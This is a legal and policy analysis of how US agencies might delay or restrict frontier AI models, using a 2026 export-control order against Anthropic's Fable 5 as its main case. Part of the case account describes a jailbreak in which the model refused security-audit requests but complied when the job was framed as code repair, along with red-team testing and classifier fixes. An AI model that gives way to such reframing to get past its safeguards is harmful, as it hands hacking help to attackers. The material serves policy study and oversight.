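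VandeHei's reporting would strengthen the licensing interpretation if more of it were public. He writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models or say whether their developers objected. The system is still voluntary if the evidence persuaded the developers, but it is effectively licensing if they refused and the government stopped them anyway.

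The informality also makes the system hard to challenge in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs most lawsuits against federal agencies, courts generally review only final agency action. A phone call asking a company to wait usually doesn't qualify, so a developer that gives in may have nothing to sue over. A customer left off the approved list would probably have an even weaker case.

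### The model that launches in three weeks

With three weeks left, the official should first ask the company for access to the version customers will use and a version without safeguards, so that CAISI can repeat the British test on both. She should also ask for the company's own test results and a list of the partners who already have the model.

The company may offer to block the exact jailbreak that the British testers used, but a slightly altered one might still work. It would be better to ask the company to fix the weakness and hold the launch until CAISI or UK AISI has tried and failed to jailbreak the revised model. The official would have about a week to spare if she asked on the first day, the company had a fix ready, and the further tests took 13 days, the time between GPT-5.6's preview and its broad release.

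If the company won't postpone, she can propose a staged release like OpenAI's, starting with customers who are unlikely to misuse the model. If it plans to publish the weights, she can ask it to offer the model as a hosted service first. The company would still reach its customers on time, and it could switch the model off if someone found another jailbreak.

The official would probably do best to have CAISI prepare the evidence and someone more senior call the developer's chief executive. CAISI has the testing agreement, but the request that delayed GPT-5.6 came from two White House offices, with the commerce secretary also involved. If the company signed the September accord, the official could also send a written summary to the board committee it promised to set up. Directors with a written government warning may be less willing to approve the launch, and they couldn't later claim they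 hadn't been told.

The company can still refuse, and launching on schedule would not break the publicly known terms of any of these commitments. If its agreement with CAISI is enforceable, the government might be able to insist on access to the model, but not on a delay. Executive Order 14409 contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. Going public would put pressure on the company, but British classification and the company's trade secrets could prevent the official from explaining what is wrong.

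She could instead try to reduce the damage. The executive order told agencies to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from the AI industry, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. If the British testers had used the model to attack a particular hospital system, the clearinghouse might get that system patched before the model's launch.

An official who asks a developer to delay, fix or withdraw a model could also say that the government will use a compulsory power if the company does not cooperate. The company's lawyers would then ask which statute grants that power and whether it covers their model.

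## Compelling information under the Defense Production Act

If the official only wants information, she can cite the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could steer industry toward military needs. Its best-known powers let the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and direct where goods go. Section 705, which is less well known, lets the president demand information from companies. The Biden administration used section 705 to make AI developers report their safety tests, and the Commerce Department could probably use it again.

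### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the act lets the president require reports from "any person", inspect that person's records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The president can use these powers by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise", which allows for a mandatory questionnaire. President Obama delegated the powers to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 of 2012. The department passed them to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also licenses exports.

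The government can demand only information that is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense, and BIS regularly runs such studies. On November 16, 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities about obstacles to 3D printing in the defense industry.

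Before making a demand, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. If the finding is British, a developer might argue that CAISI or UK AISI already has the information BIS wants. That objection would be fair if BIS asked how the jailbreak works, but weak if it asked about the company's own tests. The official should therefore ask for things the British testers couldn't see, such as whether the company had found the same weakness and who already has the model.

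Anyone who willfully refuses to provide the information commits a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, but its executives will take the prison term more seriously. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

The power to inspect "property" might let BIS demand the model itself, because the weights are the company's property and inspecting a program arguably includes running it. But Congress was probably thinking of factories and ledgers in 1950, and the Biden administration demanded only reports about models. CAISI's testing agreements are a safer way to get access to a model.

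### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports under the DPA from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These were large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

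Until the Commerce Department chose its own thresholds, the order applied these, counting each arithmetic step as one operation:

- General models: more than 10^26 operations in training.
- Models trained mainly on biological sequence data: more than 10^23 operations.
- Computing clusters: a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections between the machines.

A cluster that just meets the third threshold, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the first threshold, and real training runs are slower. Developers can also train capable models with less computing than the first threshold, so a new survey would need a different test for deciding whom to ask.

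Covered developers had to describe their training plans and security, and say who held the model's weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. In the meantime, developers had to report any tests they had run in four areas: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

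The order didn't require new tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological attack had no results to report. The interim wording also covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so it might not have covered a jailbreak that UK AISI found on its own.

BIS issued its first mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The answers are confidential, so the public can't judge how much the government learned.

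In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent version (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, companies would tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they had or planned within six months. BIS would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. BIS planned to handle biological models in a separate survey.

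BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. At the time, the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule mainly concerned future models. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticized the reliance on computing thresholds.

The proposal also covered "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of a model. BIS attributed this category to Biden's order, although it isn't in the order's list. This category would have closed the gap for foreign findings by letting BIS ask developers directly what British testers had told them.

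### What Trump revoked and what he left

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The proposed rule was still unfinished in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. BIS never put the rule into force, so it isn't binding, though BIS doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn it.

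Trump's revocation did not affect section 705, the 2012 delegation or the regulations BIS uses for industrial surveys, so a new AI survey wouldn't need a new executive order. The survey would need a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget, because the Paperwork Reduction Act bars penalties for ignoring a covered federal questionnaire that lacks one. In 2024 BIS planned to use its existing number for industrial surveys, and it could do so again if it has kept that approval current.

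The larger obstacle is political. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Republicans called Biden's reporting requirements "overreach". A Republican commerce secretary would have to revive requirements his own party had attacked, though this administration has since treated AI companies much more forcefully.

### An Act that expires on December 11

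Most of the DPA's provisions are temporary. They lapsed after September 30, 2025, and Congress revived them that November with an extension to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A defense bill then extended them to September 30, 2026. The latest extension, in a stopgap funding law the president signed on September 2, runs to December 11, 2026, according to the law's text in the Congressional Record (2026).

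Another extension is likely, because Congress has reauthorized parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950. That count comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a guide to a House bill that would extend the Act to 2031. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by August nobody had introduced a Senate version.

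If the Act lapsed again, BIS might still be able to demand information. Section 705 gives the president this power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would run to December 2028. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) doesn't list section 705 as permanent, so a company could argue that the power ends when the Act lapses.

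The government probably has the stronger argument, because otherwise the words about two more years would have no effect. It would have more trouble explaining how a new survey helps to administer an Act that has mostly expired. It could more easily justify finishing an inquiry that began before the lapse.

### Whether an industrial survey can serve safety

No court is known to have ruled on the 2024 survey, so it remains uncertain whether the government can use section 705 to check that AI models are safe.

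The best argument that the government can use the Act to compel information starts with the Act's definition of national defense, which includes homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". But Congress did some of the expanding itself in 2003, when it added critical infrastructure to the definition in the same law that expressly allowed industry studies. A study of whether American industry can protect hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks seems to fit both additions.

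In 2024, BIS also said that manufacturers were building AI into aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, where an unreliable model could cause deadly accidents, and that hostile states or terrorists might use models to develop weapons. It said it needed companies' test results to decide whether the government should invest in safer systems or in countermeasures. That purpose connects the test results to the DPA, which lets the government pay companies to expand production of critical goods.

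Opponents can argue that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was really setting up safety regulation. BIS promoted the proposal as vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the DPA contains no safety standards for AI. Quarterly reporting with no end date also looks more like supervision than a study. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are skeptical when an agency claims vast power based on unclear statutory language. Requiring reports is a modest power compared with controlling releases, so the doctrine might not apply, but a court could still ask what the reports have to do with industrial production.

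A survey of all the leading developers would probably survive a legal challenge. The statute gives the president broad discretion, and the government can easily explain why the military needs to know whether AI models are reliable.

The official's case is harder because she wants information about one company's model to decide whether to try to delay it. The DPA doesn't authorize her to delay it, so the company could argue that her questions don't help to administer the Act. Her legal position would be stronger if she asked every major developer how well its models resist this kind of jailbreak. That would look much more like an industry study and might reveal the same weakness in other companies' models, but it would also take longer.

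### The threat against Anthropic

Section 705 can't stop a launch, so the government might look to the production powers in Title I of the Act. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials threatened in February 2026 to invoke the Act against Anthropic and use its software without its agreement. The company had refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the government's terms.

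Democrats objected that the law was not meant for this. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing the administration of using the Act to "extort American companies". The administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by Friday, Lawfare reported, and chosen to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, so no court had to decide whether the threat was lawful.

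Rozenshtein distinguishes two powers in Title I. One lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' when it buys something a company already sells, and agencies use it routinely. The other lets the president make a company accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for the national defense. Rozenshtein cites the legal scholar James Baker's finding that presidents have hardly used allocation since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminum.

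Unlike the Pentagon, which wanted more access to a model, the official who has the British report wants to reduce the public's access. She could try to use the Act's allocation power to reserve the model for the military and a few approved customers. The Act's language about conditions is broad enough to support a credible argument that this is allowed.

But before controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. He must also find that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The British report doesn't support either finding. The danger is that too many people will be able to use the model, and a hospital's use of it doesn't prevent the Pentagon from using it too. Computing capacity is scarce, but an order reserving chips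 for the military would be poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak.

The official might instead try to place a government contract for a safer version of the model and require the company to prioritize it. But a retrained model looks like a new product, and Rozenshtein noted in the Pentagon's dispute that it is unclear whether the Act can force a company to make something it doesn't already make. Baker thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. By default, Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for a service it doesn't perform, although the department can direct otherwise.

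If the government could use the DPA to make a company add safeguards, it could probably use the same power to make a company remove them, so safety advocates have reason to be wary of establishing that power. Rozenshtein considered forced removal in February, and thought that forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a company's training choices count as protected speech.

The House bill would make Title I harder to use by letting the president invoke its priority powers only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would also limit control over civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

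### The same three weeks, with dates

Suppose the British report reaches BIS on Monday, December 7, 2026, and the company plans to launch on December 28. If BIS took 88 days, as it did after Biden's order, it wouldn't send its first question until March 5, 2027.

BIS could move faster now because it can adapt the 2024 questions. If it spent a week adapting them, sent them on December 14 and allowed the 30 days it proposed in 2024, the answers would be due on January 13, 16 days after the launch. If the answers were incomplete and BIS said so immediately, the corrected version would be due on January 27. One round of follow-up questions would extend the process to February 3.

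Section 705 doesn't require BIS to allow 30 days. BIS could send a subpoena on December 14 with a one-week deadline, and a cooperative company could answer by December 21. But such a company would probably have already answered an informal request. A company that wanted to resist could argue that a week is unreasonable, that BIS hasn't properly defined its purpose and, if Congress had let the Act lapse on December 11, that BIS no longer has the power. A judge can hear an urgent case within days, but the company only has to prolong the dispute until December 28.

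If all went well, BIS would have the company's test results, a list of everyone with access to the model, and perhaps sworn testimony from the head of its safety team. This evidence might show that the company had known about the weakness for months, or that it had already fixed the problem. A written answer would also be more reliable than an assurance over the phone, because lying to a federal agency is a crime.

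If the company asks for confidentiality, BIS can't disclose what it learned from the company unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defense. BIS can probably share the material with CAISI, because the Act's remaining confidentiality clause doesn't mention other federal agencies. Another clause expressly barred officials from sharing certain price-control records with those agencies, but Congress repealed it in 1992. Sending the answers to UK AISI would be riskier, so the British testers might never learn whether their warning was right.

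The company could answer every question truthfully and still launch on December 28. The government can get an injunction against someone who is violating the DPA or is about to, but releasing a dangerous model doesn't violate it. If the company refused to answer, a judge could order it to answer but would have no obvious basis for delaying the launch in the meantime. If the company published the weights on schedule, people could download them for more than two weeks before the January 13 deadline.

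## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

A survey under the Defense Production Act could not have stopped a launch, but the government has used export control law to take a released model off the market. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of companies that used it to find and patch software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source close to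 the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic told the government the release date several times and nobody objected.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon's researchers told Anthropic what they had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the findings on Thursday, June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and Jassy did so the same day. Amazon also gave officials a written report. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, though it is unclear whether they had found anything themselves.

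An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. Fable 5 was offline.

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. He required Anthropic to get a license before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. He didn't give details of the danger.

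The order did not bar Americans from using either model. But under export control law, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil has legally exported it to the foreigner's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order also covered its own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it to. The order took effect within hours because Anthropic hosted the models and could cut off access.

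Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

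On June 30 Lutnick announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after about 18 days offline. It had been on the market for three days before it went offline. Anthropic was still working with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

### A dangerous flaw or ordinary bug-fixing

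David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, gave the administration's version on X on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way to jailbreak the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted Fable back as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds his argument that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

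In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic also said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and it thought that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over this was wrong. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop new releases.

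The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had no sign before the deadline that the government saw Fable as a national security threat. Officials described hours of attempts to persuade the company. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico report that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. Calls clearly took place on Friday, but they may have begun only that morning, so both sides could be describing the same few hours.

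Sacks is probably right that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model, since Anthropic says it saw no reason to. His claim that it refused to fix the flaw is less fair. Anthropic later needed about two weeks to build a fix, so in the 90 minutes it had, it could only withdraw the model or refuse. It could have offered to suspend Fable while it worked on a fix. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, the order "would have never happened".

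Anthropic's account also changed. Its June 12 statement mentioned only finding vulnerabilities, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which it published on June 30, said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit one. That sounds more like what worried the administration, and Anthropic's later description of its safeguards lists exploit development among the things it expects to block. But the company also said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, an attacker had little reason to use Fable.

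Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, for her opinion before most people knew the report existed. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Fable refused when the researchers asked it to look for security problems but cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. She thinks this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to find flaws, fix them and check that the fixes work. In her view, the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defense.

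Moussouris's opinion deserves weight because she has designed programs for handling software flaws at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted in Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her, and no second outside expert has published an assessment of the report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so their signatures show how much they valued the model but aren't evidence of how serious the flaw was.

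The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* offers the best public argument for the government's side. Anthropic had decided that the model without safeguards was too dangerous for general release. If people could easily get past the safeguards, Fable would pose roughly the danger Anthropic had been trying to avoid, and governments intervene when other technologies pose dangers of that size. This argument is sound only if the jailbreak reaches the dangerous abilities, and on the public evidence, Amazon's didn't. Mythos stood out for combining several flaws into a complete attack without human help, and neither Moussouris nor Anthropic found anything like that in the report.

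### What ended the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look harmful. The company says the classifier stops the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that in some of the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported. Someone who words the request differently might still succeed, and Anthropic says that probably no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, but they later accepted much less.

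The fix also partly confirmed Moussouris's warning. Anthropic could block the behavior, but the classifier now flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That judgment apparently covers the safeguards Fable had on June 12, which would make the order harder to justify. But only Anthropic has reported CAISI's view, and outsiders couldn't check it because the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing assessments that month.

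Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- Early access to models that substantially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers.
- Quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, along with any new safeguards it builds in response.
- Dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
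- Work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

In his June 26 letter, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the chance that the models would reach the wrong users) and that suitable safeguards were in place. He did not say which of Anthropic's steps had persuaded him.

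The government may have had reasons besides the fix and the commitments for lifting the order. According to Transformer, an official told Axios on the first weekend that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps for a few weeks. The controls lasted two and a half weeks. If the government mainly wanted time to patch its systems, it could have lifted the order when it did regardless of what Anthropic had done to the classifier.

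Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Ratings depend on how much a technique adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools rates zero, however easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Amazon's technique would probably rate zero, but Anthropic wrote the scale after that technique led to its models being taken offline, so the rating wouldn't settle the dispute.

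### Who decided, and on what evidence

Lutnick signed the letter, and Bessent received Jassy's warning and spoke to Amodei. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the decision at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't require their formal approval.

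Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an assessment of the risk of letting the model spread. When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but the government raised no known objection to the launch. Officials sent the letter about a day after Jassy called Bessent. CAISI could have confirmed Amazon's result in that time, because the technique was simple. But if it did, nobody has published its findings, and CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards suggests it wasn't especially alarmed.

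Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. That path is voluntary, so Kessler was telling companies that the government might use another law against those who declined. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy increasingly comes in private letters to single companies.

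Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin had already sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18, in the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which statutes the department relied on and whether it had skipped a required public process. They also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the offices and contractors that had taken part. In other questions, they asked whether models still on the market could do the same things, when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem.

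The members also asked what the department would require before it lifted the restriction and who would decide, which Anthropic's engineers were then negotiating. They requested answers by June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5. Kessler's testimony three weeks later addressed the lack of interagency review but did not explain the department's test results or its standard for acting.

### Why Amazon's report worked and Britain's didn't

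Amazon's report led to an order in about a day, but no US agency is known to have acted on UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5.

The public evidence suggests that what Amazon found was no worse than the British jailbreak, which worked on long agent tasks. Those tasks are closer to a real attack than repairing code is. But a technique's danger also depends on who can use it, and an ordinary user might stumble on Amazon's approach by rewording a request. Officials could reasonably have worried more about an easy technique than a powerful one, especially once the model was in public use.

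Before the launch, Anthropic may have fixed the weakness that UK AISI found in Fable. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, says that companies receive its results, try to fix the problems and report back. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes improvements it made in 2025 after testers in both countries found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether it also fixed the weakness in Fable.

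Jassy's access to Bessent must have helped. He was already on the phone with the White House, and officials directed him to Bessent, a cabinet secretary who was working on Mythos. Amazon's warning was also unusually credible because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. It isn't publicly known whether anyone in London called an official of similar rank. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's most advanced models, but the department restricted only Anthropic's, so access doesn't explain the choice of target. An administration official told Axios that the other labs' models did not surpass the level set by Mythos.

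The government may also have been looking for a reason to act. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Anthropic had angered security officials by adding about 50 organizations to an approved list of 111 that were to get Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House never mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak. If the NSA was already pressing for controls, Amazon's report could have persuaded officials who had resisted them.

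Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would fit this explanation. However, Herrera and Nolan's sources described Jassy raising the subject almost by chance.

Hostility toward Anthropic could also have played a part. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat." Sacks denied any connection with earlier disputes. The administration had also approved the list of 111 organizations and let the Fable launch go ahead, which it might not have done if it simply wanted to hurt the company.

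The most likely explanation combines several of these. Britain gave its result to the developer, which had time to respond before launch. Amazon, by contrast, reached a senior official when the model was already public and the NSA wanted controls. The evaluations that the House members requested, and the date officials first raised concerns, could show whether Amazon's report changed the government's mind or gave it grounds for a decision it already favored.

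## Whether export control law covers access to a model

Even if the administration was right about the danger of Fable 5, Lutnick needed a law that let him restrict it. He used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the Commerce Department carries out through its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They control exports of goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses, and deal mainly with items that leave the country or are given to foreigners. When someone in Canada types a question into Fable 5, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only an answer goes to Canada, so it is debatable whether Anthropic has exported anything.

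Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the order had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework. Later that week, Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Lutnick had expanded laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it. Both descriptions are fair, because the law applies much more clearly to some things the government might want to control than to others.

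### The two provisions in the letter

Normally an exporter checks the government's control list to see whether a product needs a license for a particular country. An "is informed" letter adds a license requirement for one company. ECRA requires the department to have a process for notifying people individually. A letter can take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually needs.

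The department's export bureau, BIS, has sent such letters for years. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says BIS has used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before publishing a broader rule. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Nvidia received letters about some of its products as recently as 2025. Those letters concerned particular goods going to particular customers or countries.

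The June letter was much broader. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes its demand for a license before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. Under the EAR, "foreign person" covers most people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, as well as companies not incorporated in the United States.

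Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, dates from a January 2021 rule and is meant to keep American products away from hostile military intelligence services. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* gives the text, which allows the agency to require a license for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or be put to a military-intelligence use, in a listed country. The listed countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea.

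The definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence use means developing, operating or maintaining weapons and certain other military items to support such an organization. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, said he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, so he seems to have named the risk without supporting facts.

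Section 744.22 helps the government because it covers any item subject to the EAR, including items that aren't on the control list, and no AI model is on the list. It also covers diversion, so BIS only has to show that the GRU might get the model through somebody else, not that Anthropic was selling to the GRU. Anthropic sold accounts to the public, so a GRU officer using a false identity might well have got one.

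*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the fear has a factual basis, given the hacking abilities reported for these models. But it says that BIS had never used these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever the country or use. It is hard to read "specific exports" as covering all exports to everyone. The section's presumption that BIS will deny a license also makes sense for the GRU but not for a Canadian programmer.

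The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, is a weaker basis. It requires the commerce secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", in the wording LegalFix reproduces, so subsection (a) has to be satisfied first. The secretary can then start with temporary measures, such as telling one company that it needs a license, which sounds like what Lutnick's letter did.

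Under subsection (a), the president leads a process in which the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments identify emerging technologies essential to national security. The process must include a notice and comment period, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. The departments must also consider how far each technology has developed abroad, how export controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread.

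The government has published no record that the departments identified frontier models in this way. Kessler, who said the order skipped interagency review, may be right that section 744.22 doesn't require it. But under section 4817, the secretary can control only technologies identified through the interagency process, so skipping it seems to leave him without a technology to put interim controls on.

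The government could argue that interim controls would be useless if they had to wait for public comment, but once a technology had been identified, the department could still use an interim control to act before it had written a detailed regulation. The government could also cite BIS's 2018 request for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies, which included neural networks and natural language processing. But BIS was asking which technologies to identify, and those categories are broad enough to include spam filters. The House members who wrote to Lutnick in June raised this problem, and also asked whether he would use notice and comment if he planned to apply the control to other developers.

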